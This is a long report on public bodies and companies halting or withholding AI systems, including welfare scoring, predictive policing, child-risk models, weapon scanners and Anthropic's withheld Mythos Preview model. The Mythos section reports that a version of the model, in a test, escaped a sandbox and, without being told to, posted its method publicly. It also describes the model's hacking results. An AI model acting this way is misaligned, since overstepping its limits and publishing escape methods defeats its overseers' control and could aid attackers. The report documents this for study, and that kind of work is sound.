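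Sources give several dates for the end of Smart Check because it ended in stages. The register gives September 2023, which is probably when the city stopped using the model on applications. The political decision to stop the pilot came in late November. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the city shelved the project "altogether" in autumn 2024. The November decision probably ended live testing, and the later one ended any plan to continue development. The November date has better support, since Groot Wassink announced that decision in a public meeting, whereas the Lighthouse article does not identify who made the later one. By March 2025, Bodaar was certain that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

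The project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city warned that this was only an estimate, because existing teams had done most of the work. If the projected savings of €2.4 million a year had been realistic, the model would have paid for itself in under three months, so cost is unlikely to have been the main reason for stopping.

The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, not long after the pilot ended, on a proposal the executive had made in December. According to the official explanation in Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. The explanation does not mention Smart Check, and the timing alone is not evidence of a connection.

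### Did the method work, or was the idea wrong?

The case for the city's approach is that its safeguards worked. The team tested for bias, published the system in the register and tried it on a limited number of people. When the results were bad, the city stopped before using the model on all welfare applicants. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, believes that finding a fair solution will require trial and error. He also asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

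De Zwart draws the opposite lesson. He argues that the city used every recommended tool but should never have attempted the project, because officials should not use data about past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that the organisation similarly wants a ban on risk profiling by governments, and wants public bodies to stop using such systems now, without waiting for the law.

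Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, takes a position between them. In a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts concluded that fairness measures alone can neither prove nor prevent discrimination. They can show how large a difference between groups is, but not whether there is a good reason for it. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she says she partly agrees with Amnesty but thinks careful work could succeed in some cases. She also doubts it would be worth the cost, and suggests that preventing fraud in the first place might be better.

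The pilot weakens the claim that careful preparation is enough to make welfare scoring fair, since Smart Check had passed its bias test and several expert reviews and still failed with real applicants. It does not prove that welfare scoring can never be fair, because the city tested only one model, with a cutoff that was probably wrong, on a fairly small number of people. The Participation Council's objection does not depend on the pilot's result. If it is disproportionate to score every applicant in order to find a few, the objection would also apply to a more accurate model, and the city could have settled the question in March 2022 at much lower cost.

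Ending the pilot did nothing about the bias that the city had found among its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that the city had gone back to a process with biases of its own. The city still had reason to stop. The model had increased the number of investigations without finding a clearly larger share of problems, so there was no good evidence that applicants would be better off with it.

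Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. The draft letter to the council, from mid-2024, acknowledges that the city cannot fully prevent bias because everyone has some. It proposes another pilot, in which enforcement staff would check some people at random as well as those they suspect. If investigators find problems equally often in both groups, staff suspicion is a poor guide to who should be investigated. Random checks would also show how common problems are among ordinary applicants, which the city needed to know before it chose a cutoff for Smart Check.

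## Trying a product and deciding not to keep or buy it

Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so its staff could change the training data, share the code with journalists and choose their own cutoff. An organisation that buys a product usually has less control. The supplier may keep the model secret, and the only accuracy figures available before a trial may be the supplier's. The contract determines what the buyer can test and when it can leave, and the buyer starts paying before it knows whether the product works.

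British councils have used "risk-based verification", commercial software that sorts benefit claims by their risk of fraud. Redden and colleagues report that suppliers kept the reasons for the ratings confidential. In North Tyneside, the software delayed claims by wrongly rating them high-risk, and staff usually could not find out why. Bristol dropped its system in 2020, after about six years, because it had found very few fraudulent claims and saved little work. Both councils had put the software into regular use. Testing it on closed claims would probably have exposed the same faults earlier, even without access to the model.

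### Burglary alerts in Baden-Württemberg

Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, a commercial product based on the observation that burglars often strike again nearby within days. Three times a day, the software imported new burglary reports and compared the location, method of entry and stolen goods with patterns from past years. If it predicted another burglary nearby and a police analyst accepted the prediction, patrols concentrated on the area within 500 metres of the first burglary for seven days.

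Gerstner notes in *Predictive Policing* (2019) that suppliers advertise predictive policing software as a way to stop burglaries before they happen. Counting correct predictions cannot test this claim, because a prediction looks wrong when patrols scare the burglar away and right when they fail to. The buyer needs to know how many burglaries would have happened without the alerts.

The police had trouble finding independent evaluations of such products, so they commissioned one from the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg, where Gerstner worked. The first trial ran from October 2015 to April 2016 in and around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe. The institute had no part in planning the trial and could not include an experiment. It found some encouraging signs but could not tell whether the alerts had caused them. The police kept using the software until its licence ran out after December 2016, then stopped,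 partly because the results were unclear.

They started a second trial in August 2017. Two months later, the state's data protection commissioner publicised the first evaluation in a press release, *Big Data bei der Polizei* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2017), which described the effects as "sobering". It reported hardly any positive effects, a more definite conclusion than the evidence allowed.

The second trial included an experiment, which Gerstner and Dohse (2023) describe in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*. Each time an analyst accepted a prediction, a web application decided at random whether to send the alert to local police or withhold it. When it withheld an alert, officers still responded to the original burglary as usual. The researchers considered withholding alerts ethical because nobody had shown that they prevented burglaries, and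 the patrols might have been more useful elsewhere. Analysts could override the random choice if they saw an unusual cluster of crime, which happened five times.

The alerts did change what the police did. Patrol time in the affected areas rose by about 100% to 125% after an alert, compared with 30% to 75% after a withheld alert or a burglary with no alert. The effect on burglary was much less clear. The table gives the share of alerts with no further burglary in the alert area:

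| Type of alert | Alert sent | Alert withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Generated automatically | 82% | 67% |
| Created by an analyst | 73% | 84% |

Sending the alert seemed to help in the first row and do harm in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across the 169 alerts in the main analysis, sending one was associated with 0.16 fewer follow-up burglaries on average. If the alerts had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 31% of the time.

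Gerstner and Dohse then adjusted for other factors, including the change in police presence and the distance to the nearest major road junction. The estimate grew to 0.29 fewer burglaries per alert and became statistically significant. For comparison, there were about 0.42 follow-up burglaries per withheld alert on average.

The simple comparison deserves more weight, because random assignment had already made the two groups comparable on average. Adjusting for distance to a junction is reasonable, since an alert cannot change that distance. But alerts are supposed to prevent burglary by increasing police presence, so adjusting for police presence can distort the estimate of their total effect. The researchers also tried several models, and struggled to explain why the effect appeared only after they added the distance to a junction.

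### Why an effect on burglary was hard to detect

Few alerts had any follow-up burglary to prevent, which was the main difficulty. The counts for analyst-created alerts in Stuttgart imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 burglaries per alert. With 169 alerts in two groups of about equal size, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 0.24, so the true effect could have been anything from 0.40 fewer burglaries per alert to 0.08 more.

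To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d*, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

alerts, where *s* is the standard deviation. With *s* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.16, that comes to about 390 in each group, or nearly 800 in total. The second trial produced 0.81 accepted alerts a day, so an experiment of that size would have taken more than two and a half years.

Burglary was falling almost everywhere in Germany at the time. Police recorded 167,136 home burglaries in 2015 and 116,540 in 2017, a drop of 30%. Between the winters of the two trials, burglaries fell by about 20% in Stuttgart and 45% in the Karlsruhe police area. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after the purchase would have credited the software with a decline that also happened in places without it. One analyst made a similar mistake in an interview, reasoning that if there were hardly any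 follow-up burglaries, the software must be having some effect.

The experiment could also have missed burglars moving to a neighbouring town to avoid the patrols, which would lower the count inside the circle without preventing any burglaries. Many burglaries also happened outside the areas where PRECOBS could normally make predictions. In the rural district of Calw, only 3 of the 69 burglaries during the first trial fell inside those areas.

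Stuttgart recorded an average of 79 hours of police work per alert. That is about 270 hours per burglary prevented using the more favourable estimate of 0.29 burglaries prevented per alert, and about 490 hours using the simple estimate of 0.16. These figures overstate the extra work, because police also patrolled after burglaries when there was no alert, but they show why a product with a small effect might not be worth buying.

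Redden and colleagues put the cost of the whole trial at about €500,000. They report that the police and the outside review considered the product too inefficient, and that the state's interior minister, Thomas Strobl, stopped the project. In their 2023 report, however, Gerstner and Dohse left open whether the benefits justified the costs. Even without proof that PRECOBS had no effect, it was reasonable to decide that a small and uncertain benefit was not worth the money and officers' time.

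Some staff would have liked to keep it. Analysts in Stuttgart especially valued its maps and crime summaries, which gave them in minutes what had taken hours. Saving time may be a good reason to buy mapping software, but it is not evidence that the predictions work. According to Redden and colleagues, the state then explored software for understanding crime patterns, without the predictions.

### Hackney's seven children

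The London borough of Hackney ended its trial with much less evidence. From 2015 it tested the Early Help Profiling System, made by the company Xantura. The system combined records on matters such as school exclusions, youth offending and domestic abuse to alert social workers to families who might need support.

CYP Now's *Early Help Profiling System* includes the claim that the product could save each council £1.3 million a year. London Councils, the boroughs' umbrella body, brought in the trial and also promoted the product. Its *Venture Spotlight* presented the system as the way to protect children whom nobody knows to be vulnerable.

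Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019) reports that the system identified seven children who would benefit from early help and whom the council had not known about. Hackney had paid Xantura £361,400 over four years, about a quarter of it funded by a London innovation programme. That is roughly £52,000 per child. The true figure may be lower, because an earlier Hackney Citizen article, *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families*, said some of the payments might have been for other work.

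The figure of seven children is also hard to interpret without knowing how many families the system flagged. Redden and colleagues describe monthly lists of 10 to 20 families. A year of these lists would contain 120 to 240 entries, possibly with repeats, so new cases may have been a very small share of the total. The number of children in need whom the system missed is also unknown.

Accounts conflict on whether anyone acted on the alerts. Redden and colleagues cite a 2018 report that the system had led to early support for 400 families. The council said the alerts ran alongside its usual work and prompted no action. The figure of 400 may include families whom social workers were already helping. The council's statement is the more direct evidence, but a published evaluation would have settled the question.

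Hackney decided not to continue because it had less data than expected and the quality varied. It also acknowledged that social workers routinely had access to the kind of information the system used, which may explain why the system found so few new children. The council could have discovered much of this by checking a sample of records before paying for several years of software and consultancy.

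Xantura asked for commercial secrecy, and the council at first refused to disclose which datasets the system used, which made the trial harder to judge from outside. The company withdrew its request two months later. The council also did not tell families that it was using their data this way. It said that the system received no data on race or religion and that it would need a separate analysis to see how alerts fell across such groups. Evaluators need this data to check for bias, even if the model does not use it.

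Hackney could not recover the £361,400 by carrying on, so the relevant comparison was between the cost of another year and what the system was likely to add during it. Hackney seems to have made roughly this comparison, since it said the insights did not justify further investment.

### Illinois found out after launch

Illinois's child welfare department, by contrast, decommissioned a product, Rapid Safety Feedback, that it had already put into regular use. The system gave every child reported to the state's abuse hotline a score from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or serious injury in the next two years. Eckerd Connects, a non-profit, and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology, supplied the system, which reportedly cost $366,000.

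The department awarded the contract in 2015 without competitive bidding. The state's inspector general later found that officials had wrongly processed it as a grant instead of a purchase. Few of the cancellations that Redden and colleagues collected involved procurement problems, but in this case skipping competitive bidding meant the department lost an obvious chance to ask for a test. Redden and colleagues could not find any impact assessment or user testing.

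The scores overwhelmed caseworkers. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that the system rated thousands of children as needing urgent protection, and gave 369 children under nine a "100 percent chance" of death or serious injury within two years. The department could have checked these predictions on old cases by counting how many children with the highest scores had come to serious harm. Eckerd later said that it regretted the wording and that frontline caseworkers should never have received the raw scores.

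The system also failed to predict two widely reported child deaths. Two cases are too few to estimate what share of such deaths it would miss, but reporters found a more general fault behind them in the department's records, which contained errors and often did not link a child's case to those of siblings or other adults in the home. After the official who had introduced the system resigned, a new director let the contract end in December 2017.

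Hackney and Illinois both found problems with their data, Hackney during a trial that the council says did not affect how it treated families, and Illinois while caseworkers were receiving alerts about real investigations.

### New York's weapon scanners

In the summer of 2024, New York police tried scanners made by Evolv, an American security company, at 20 subway stations over 30 days. The scanners use sensors and AI to pick out people who may be carrying weapons, so that officers can search them. The police department published these results:

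| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 |
| False alarms | 118 |
| Knives found | 12 |
| Guns found | 0 |

False alarms made up 4.3% of scans. If each knife came from a separate alarm, there were 130 alarms, and only 12 of them, or 9.2%, found a weapon. The share of alarms that find a weapon is more useful for deciding whether to buy, because every alarm takes up an officer's time and may lead to a search. Some knives are legal to carry in New York, so the share that found an illegal weapon may have been even lower.

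The scanners may have found no guns because nobody carried one, or because they missed any that people did carry. Too few passengers carry weapons for a month of ordinary scans to measure what share of weapons the scanners detect. The police could have measured this by sending officers through with concealed test weapons, in different bags and at different times of day. They could also have compared the scanners with an equal number of random bag searches.

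When the department released the figures in October 2024, it said it was still evaluating the trial and had not signed a contract with Evolv. It did not say it had rejected the scanners, but outsiders can use the published counts to judge the trial themselves.

Less information is available about the prototypes that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had dropped by January 2025, including the two it had praised as successful proofs of concept. A proof of concept can work well on a few chosen cases without being tested against the volume, missing records or old software of a working office. A buyer should therefore ask what a supplier's successful demonstration tested.

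### What to secure before the trial

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the supplier still wants the sale. It should use that power to make sure that the trial can produce a clear result and that the buyer can leave if the result is bad.

The buyer should start by giving the supplier a set of closed cases with the outcomes removed. It can then compare the product's output with those outcomes without access to the model's code. The cases must be new to the supplier, or the product may do well because it has already learned from them. The buyer should also check that the necessary records exist and can be linked, preferably in a short first stage with its own small fee. If Hackney had bought only that stage, it might have spent much less before stopping.

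The contract should give the evaluator a log of every score, including scores for people the product did not flag, with the date, cutoff and software version. Otherwise the evaluator cannot measure recall, and a supplier could change the product during the trial without anyone noticing. The evaluator should also help plan the trial. In Baden-Württemberg, the same institute could run an experiment only in the second trial, almost two years after the first had begun.

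A stop clause should make ending the contract the default. The licence should expire on a fixed date unless a named official has seen the results and approved an extension. The PRECOBS licence worked somewhat like this after the first trial, since the police would have had to act to keep the software. Automatic renewal makes continuing the default instead. The clause should also let the buyer leave early without a penalty if the product misses its pass mark, and require the supplier to return or delete the buyer's data.

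Without such a clause, a buyer may depend on a regulator to get out of a contract. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. The proposed settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, many of which ran for several years, but the schools could have asked for that right at the start.

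The contract should also require publication of the results by a fixed date, whether or not the buyer keeps the product. It should let the supplier correct factual errors but not block the report. Some secrecy about code may be reasonable, but not about the types of data used, the error figures or the reasons for stopping. Other buyers need the results promptly. Gerstner and Dohse's evaluation appeared in July 2023, about four years after Baden-Württemberg ended its project, too late to help a police force that was considering a similar product in the meantime.

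Finally, the contract should name what the product has to outperform. For burglary alerts, this was the normal police response, and for Hackney it would have been the families that social workers found through their usual work. If the organisation leaves the comparison until later, the old process may have changed or stopped, as Amsterdam found when it had no comparison group. The supplier also has to agree to what the comparison requires, such as withholding half of the alerts.

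Suppliers may refuse these terms or raise their price, and a single council may be too small to insist. Buying jointly would help. London Councils invited all the London boroughs to take part in the profiling trial, and Redden and colleagues name four councils that did. A shared contract could have required a single published evaluation across all four, which would have covered more cases than any one council had and informed the boroughs that were still deciding.

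## Who has the authority to refuse

Baden-Württemberg's interior minister ended the PRECOBS trials, a member of Amsterdam's executive stopped Smart Check, and a new director let the Illinois contract lapse. All three had the authority to do so, but many of the people who examine AI systems most closely can only advise. This section compares the authority of an advisory committee, a politician, an agency's own leadership and an outside evidence body.

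### An advisory committee in the West Midlands

In 2019 the Police and Crime Commissioner for the West Midlands, an elected official who oversees the police force around Birmingham, set up an ethics committee to review the force's data projects. Its members are volunteers with expertise in fields such as law and data science, who sit alongside representatives of the police and the commissioner. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes the committee's role as purely advisory. The committee can recommend approval, changes or rejection, or ask for more information, but it has no budget or powers, and the chief constable makes the operational decisions.

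In November 2019 the committee reviewed a model from the National Data Analytics Solution, a Home Office-funded programme that the force led for several other forces. The model scored people already known to the police on how likely they were to commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. The programme team considered it nearly ready for use.

West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) gave the model's precision as 54% in the West Midlands and 74% in West Yorkshire. The team's slides, West Midlands Police's *NDAS* (2019), gave a single figure of 73%. In the briefing note, the force also argued that wrong forecasts would have "minimal impact on individual rights", because officers would treat a score as only one source of information.

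The minutes in West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2019) record how the team defended the 54%. Of about 2.4 million people in the data, roughly 1,300 (0.05%) had committed a first offence of this kind, so a list that was right more than half the time would be about 1,000 times better than picking people at random. An improvement that large is a reason to check the data, because a model can appear to do improbably well when its training or test files are set up wrongly.

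Committee members asked whether the police already knew that these people were high-risk. They also thought 54% was very low for a system that could lead police to intervene in someone's life, and they had seen neither legal advice nor a data protection assessment specific to the model. They voted unanimously that they needed more information before they could advise on the model.

### The coding error and the vote to reject

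West Midlands Police's *Proposed Approach to develop an Ethical Framework* (2020), a paper for the committee's March meeting, reports that the project team itself had found a coding error in the definition of the training dataset while preparing the model for use. The team no longer considered it feasible, with the data available, to identify people before a first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision".

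Press reports that summer put the corrected precision at 14% to 19% in the West Midlands and 9% to 18% in West Yorkshire. Out of 100 people flagged in the West Midlands, at least 81 would not have gone on to commit such an offence, compared with 46 under the original figure. The corrected model was still far better than chance, but its precision was well below the 50% minimum the team had set for its list of high-risk people.

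The team immediately began looking for another version of the problem that the model could solve. One committee member asked why the team was doing this before working out why the first version had failed. In its advice, published with the force's replies in West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee* (2020), the committee asked the team to consider whether police data could support this kind of prediction at all. The committee again requested more information.

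In July the team returned with a redesigned model that listed the 100 people at highest risk and helped officers to prioritise people they were already considering. The team now justified the model's precision by comparing it with that of the force's own choices, and said early results were better. This comparison was more useful than a fixed 50% threshold, and the committee had asked for something like it in November. But the team had changed its standard after the model failed to meet the old one, and the results were preliminary.

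The committee voted unanimously to advise rejection. According to the minutes in West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), the team had not shown how the model would improve on current decisions, why its accuracy was sufficient, or how the police would avoid harming young people who were wrongly flagged. The committee had raised these concerns more than once. One member felt that the project was "being pushed forward no matter what", and several others agreed. The team replied that the model would not go ahead without the committee's consideration, but did not promise to seek its approval.

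The committee voted on seven projects that day. It rejected only this one, approved three subject to changes and asked for more information on the other three. At the same meeting, the force's own data laboratory reported that it had dropped a model meant to predict violence from reports of community tension because it could find no usable link between the two. The committee praised that decision, which left it with nothing to advise on.

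### What the force did next

The violence model did not go into use. By June 2021 it was "paused due to the inclusion of predictive analytics", according to West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2021). That explanation mentions neither the coding error nor the committee's vote. The programme then proposed a separate violent crime tool with no predictive modelling, which West Midlands Police (2022) described in a submission.

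The Home Office programme's funding ended on 30 September 2022. The team closed the programme and deleted its data in October, but the force kept the code (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice*, 2023). In April 2023 a chief superintendent asked for a new project to find events that come before a person's involvement in serious violence (West Midlands Police, *Serious Violence Precursors*, 2023). The similar subject alone does not make this project a revival of the old model.

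The committee probably made it harder for the force to launch the model, but the corrected figures would have been a strong reason to stop even without its vote. After the committee first requested information, the team continued preparing the model for use and found the error during that work.

Oswald (2022) describes the same weakness in the committee's wider record. Her paper, *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*, reviews 18 projects that the committee considered between April 2019 and September 2020. The committee depended on the force to explain what each analysis was for and how it might affect people. It could not start an investigation, and had not yet been able to monitor a tool in live use. Oswald chairs the committee and acknowledges that this could make her too supportive of it, so her criticisms carry more weight than her praise.

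Oswald also led the 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 26 people, 16 of them from the committee, the police or the data laboratory. Interviewees widely agreed that the committee's scrutiny was meaningful, but some were concerned that projects did not return to it after going live. The data scientists who presented projects also had no control over how officers would use the models, so they could not promise the committee what would happen to a person a model flagged.

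### A minister in New Zealand

New Zealand's child-risk model began as research for the Ministry of Social Development. In 2012 a team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan used 132 pieces of information, mostly from benefit and child protection records, to predict which young children in families on benefits would be maltreated. About 48% of the children in the top tenth of risk scores had a confirmed finding of maltreatment by age five.

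The ministry then considered scoring every child at birth. Officials proposed an observational study that would score about 60,000 newborns, roughly a year's births, and check two years later whether the predictions had come true. Nobody would act on the scores in the meantime. Anne Tolley, the minister, refused. Her handwritten comments on the proposal, which became public in July 2015, included "not on my watch" and an objection to treating children as "lab rats".

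The officials had a sound scientific reason for not acting on the scores, because successful help would have made a correct prediction look wrong, as with the burglary patrols in the PRECOBS trials. The children in the study would still have received any help they would normally have had.

But the ministry would have known which babies its model rated most at risk. If a quarter of the 6,000 highest-scoring newborns had later been maltreated, officials would have held a list that included those 1,500 children and, by design, done nothing with it. Sealing the scores until the study ended would have kept officials from seeing individual names, but people could still have objected that the government had chosen not to look at them.

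Testing the model on children born several years earlier, using only the records available at their birth, could have answered much of the question without such a dilemma. The test would not show how the model performed on the newest records, but it would reveal a weak model before anyone had to score a newborn.

Tolley's refusal stopped that study, but Vaithianathan and colleagues later used the modelling approach in a screening tool for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county began using the tool in 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate.

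### New Zealand Police and Clearview

In early 2020, New Zealand police officers tried Clearview AI, which compares a photograph with billions of images collected from the internet. They did not have clearance from the police commissioner and had not consulted the privacy commissioner. The press revealed the trial in May. Police said the software had been of very limited value to investigations and that they would not use it again.

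An agency's leaders are well placed to make this kind of decision because they can see which searches helped an investigation and can order staff to stop. But in this case they decided after officers had already uploaded people's photographs to a foreign company. Rejecting the software because it was not useful also leaves open whether police should use it if it improves. The objection to Clearview collecting faces without consent would apply however many suspects the software found.

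In a more lasting change, police introduced a policy requiring staff to get approval before testing new technology, and set up a panel of outside experts to advise on it. They also commissioned a review of facial recognition from the researchers Nessa Lynch and Andrew Chen. After the review came out in December 2021, police said they would not use live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, until they better understood its effects. This commitment was wider than the Clearview decision because it covered any supplier, but it did not rule out comparing still photographs with police records.

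### Evidence bodies and the "research only" option

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses treatments and technologies for England's health service. In September 2023 it published guidance on AI software that analyses chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer in patients referred by their family doctors. NICE considered 14 products and found too little relevant evidence on how accurate they were for these patients or whether using them improved care.

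NICE recommended more research before the health service adopted the software for this purpose. Hospitals that already used it could continue only if they evaluated it and a clinician also reviewed the images. A recommendation for research differs from a plain refusal because it identifies the missing evidence and gives suppliers and hospitals a way to collect it. It also differs from conditional approval because, by default, hospitals outside a study should not start using the product.

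If any hospital can call its purchase an evaluation, a "research only" decision does little to prevent ordinary use of the system. To restrict use effectively, the decision has to require a protocol, a comparison, a fixed number of patients and an end date.

Hospitals did not have to follow NICE's advice on these products. In 2023 the government set aside £21 million to help hospitals buy AI for images such as chest X-rays and CT scans, and it awarded the money within weeks of the NICE guidance. By June 2025 about a third of the 66 hospital trusts in the programme were still not using their tools on patients, but the main causes were slow contracting and technical work.

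NICE has been more favourable where the evidence and risks were different. In January 2025 it allowed urgent care staff to use four AI products that help detect fractures on X-rays while hospitals collected more evidence, provided clinicians still reviewed each image. This did not reverse the lung cancer decision, which concerned other products and a disease in which a missed sign can be fatal.

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on programmes that test apparently healthy people, took a similar approach to breast screening. A 2021 review for the committee examined earlier studies comparing 36 AI systems with radiologists and found that 34 of the systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. The committee advised that the evidence did not support using AI in the screening programme. In February 2025 the government announced a trial involving nearly 700,000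 women to provide better evidence, without approving routine use.

### Does independence matter most?

| | West Midlands committee | New Zealand minister | New Zealand Police leaders | NICE on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | Yes, on the ministry | Yes, on the force | No |
| Independent of the sponsor? | Largely, though police have seats | No, the minister heads the sponsor's department | No | Yes |
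| Access to data | What the project team provides | Officials' advice | Its own searches, but not Clearview's system | Published studies and company evidence |
| Timing | After building, before use | Before the study | After a trial on real cases | After some hospitals had begun use |
| Publication | Most papers and minutes | No specific duty to publish a refusal | No specific duty to publish the trial | Guidance and evidence as a matter of course |

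The two most independent reviewers in these cases, the West Midlands committee and NICE, could not order anyone to stop. The minister and the police leadership could, but neither was independent of the organisation that wanted the system. People who design reviews often treat independence as the most important safeguard, because a sponsor has an interest in approving its own project, but these cases show that an independent reviewer may have no power to refuse.

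The project team found the coding error because it had the code and the data. The committee was independent but had only a briefing paper and a presentation. Outside reviewers who cannot rerun the test have to trust the sponsor's figures, however sceptical they are.

Still, the outsiders asked questions that the sponsors had neglected. The West Midlands committee wanted to know what the model added to existing police knowledge, while the team emphasised how much better it was than chance. In New Zealand, an independent reviewer whose approval was required for trials might have objected before any officer used Clearview. Reviewers seem to need independence most when deciding what to ask, access when checking the answers, and authority when getting the organisation to act on them. These four cases were chosen because they ended in some form of refusal, so they cannot show which of the three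 matters most in general.

A committee could have more influence than the one in the West Midlands without having a veto. The force could require the chief constable to publish a written response whenever the committee votes to reject a model, and forbid the team to prepare the model for use until the response is published. The committee would also need access to a data scientist who could rerun the tests. Advice can be enough when the organisation is willing to listen. In Japan, the agency followed the expert panel's recommendation to postpone the child protection tool. Data protection regulators are independent and have the power to ban a system, but they can use that power only when the law on personal data gives them grounds.

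### When a politician ignores the evidence

A minister can refuse a good system because a headline looks bad, and the public may never learn what it lost. Tolley's decision is open to this criticism, since she stopped a study meant to find out whether the predictions worked. Her objection also relied partly on the scores being informative, because if they were worthless, leaving a high-scoring baby without extra help would be no worse than leaving any other baby without it.

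Reasonable people can agree on how accurate a score is and still disagree about whether a government should score every newborn, or whether it may observe children it believes to be in danger without intervening, in order to run a cleaner experiment. An elected minister has a better claim to decide these questions than a data scientist or an evidence body, because voters can remove the minister.

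This defence does not cover every political refusal. A minister who rejects a model because it is inaccurate should have to produce evidence. One way to tell whether a refusal rests on evidence or values is to ask what test result would have changed the decision. If a precision of 80%, for example, would have been enough, the organisation should run the test or explain why it is too costly or harmful. If no result would have been enough, the refusal rests on values, and the minister should make it before the organisation pays for a model.

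## Companies that hold back their own models

A company that develops AI models reviews a product it hopes to sell, whereas a public body usually reviews a system it would use itself. The company's own staff write the rules, run the tests and decide whether to release the model, and the company loses income if they decide against it. They have full access to the model and full authority to block its release, but little independence from the people who want to release it.

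The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. It has published its rules, many of its test results and some of its reasons, so outsiders can compare them.

### How a release framework works

A release framework links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets thresholds for four capabilities. One is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic scientific education to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. If a model may have crossed that threshold, the company promises safeguards such as blocking dangerous requests with filters and rewarding outsiders who find ways around them.

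Staff experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. They normally tell the board afterwards. The board has to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway.

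In 2024 Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough below each of these thresholds. The concern behind the change was reasonable, since tests chosen a year earlier can miss new dangers. But the people making that argument can now choose their evidence after seeing the results.

Even a numerical threshold can depend on judgement. For automated AI research, the main numerical test is whether the rate of progress has doubled, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported gains above the earlier trend. The company attributed them to human research and concluded that the model was below the threshold, though with less confidence than for any previous model.

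### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known weaknesses in real software. The company's previous best model succeeded 67% of the time.

A test on the Firefox web browser showed a larger change. The previous model had turned known bugs into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview did so very reliably. The evaluators had removed some of Firefox's defences, so success in the test did not mean the model could take over an ordinary user's computer. Almost every successful attack relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed.

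Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than 10 hours. The network had no active defenders. The model failed a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

The results support caution about a general release, because some of the millions of users would want to attack poorly defended networks. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. But a company can benefit from describing its product as dangerously powerful, which is a reason to give the outside tests more weight than the announcement.

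Anthropic's decision not to release the model did not stem from its scaling policy, according to a footnote in the system card. None of the policy's four thresholds specifically covers hacking, and the company had concluded under the policy that catastrophic risks remained low. The executives could have released the model without breaking their own rules, but they held it back on the basis of the test results. The case is therefore good evidence that testing influenced a release decision, though it does little to show that a formal gate did.

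### Withheld from the public, used by others

Anthropic staff had been using early versions of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. For the first time, the company had held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage company systems.

Internal use still carried risk. In one test, a simulated user told a version already deployed inside the company to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. It did both, and then, without being told to, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. The company reports that it saw the most serious incidents only in earlier versions, but staff had been using some of them.

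Anthropic also gave outside organisations access to the model. *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them. The price was $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits.

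Mythos Preview therefore went into regular use with a restricted group, unlike the West Midlands violence model, which police never used. Limiting access can protect the public from misuse by strangers, but it does little about a model that behaves badly with authorised users. A company that announces it has "withheld" a model should state who can still use it, for what purpose, and whether the same filters apply. The same filters did not apply to Mythos Preview. Anthropic monitored its partners' requests for signs of misuse but did not block them, because people defending a network need to ask many of the same questions as people attacking one.

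Restrictions can also be temporary. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, citing possible misuse, and released it that November after publishing smaller versions. Anthropic later divided its strongest model into two products. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch, Claude Mythos 5 went first to selected partners, while the public could buy Claude Fable 5, a version with extra precautions. When a company releases a restricted model in a changed form, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, the extra filters are the main thing to evaluate.

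### The pause of November 2026

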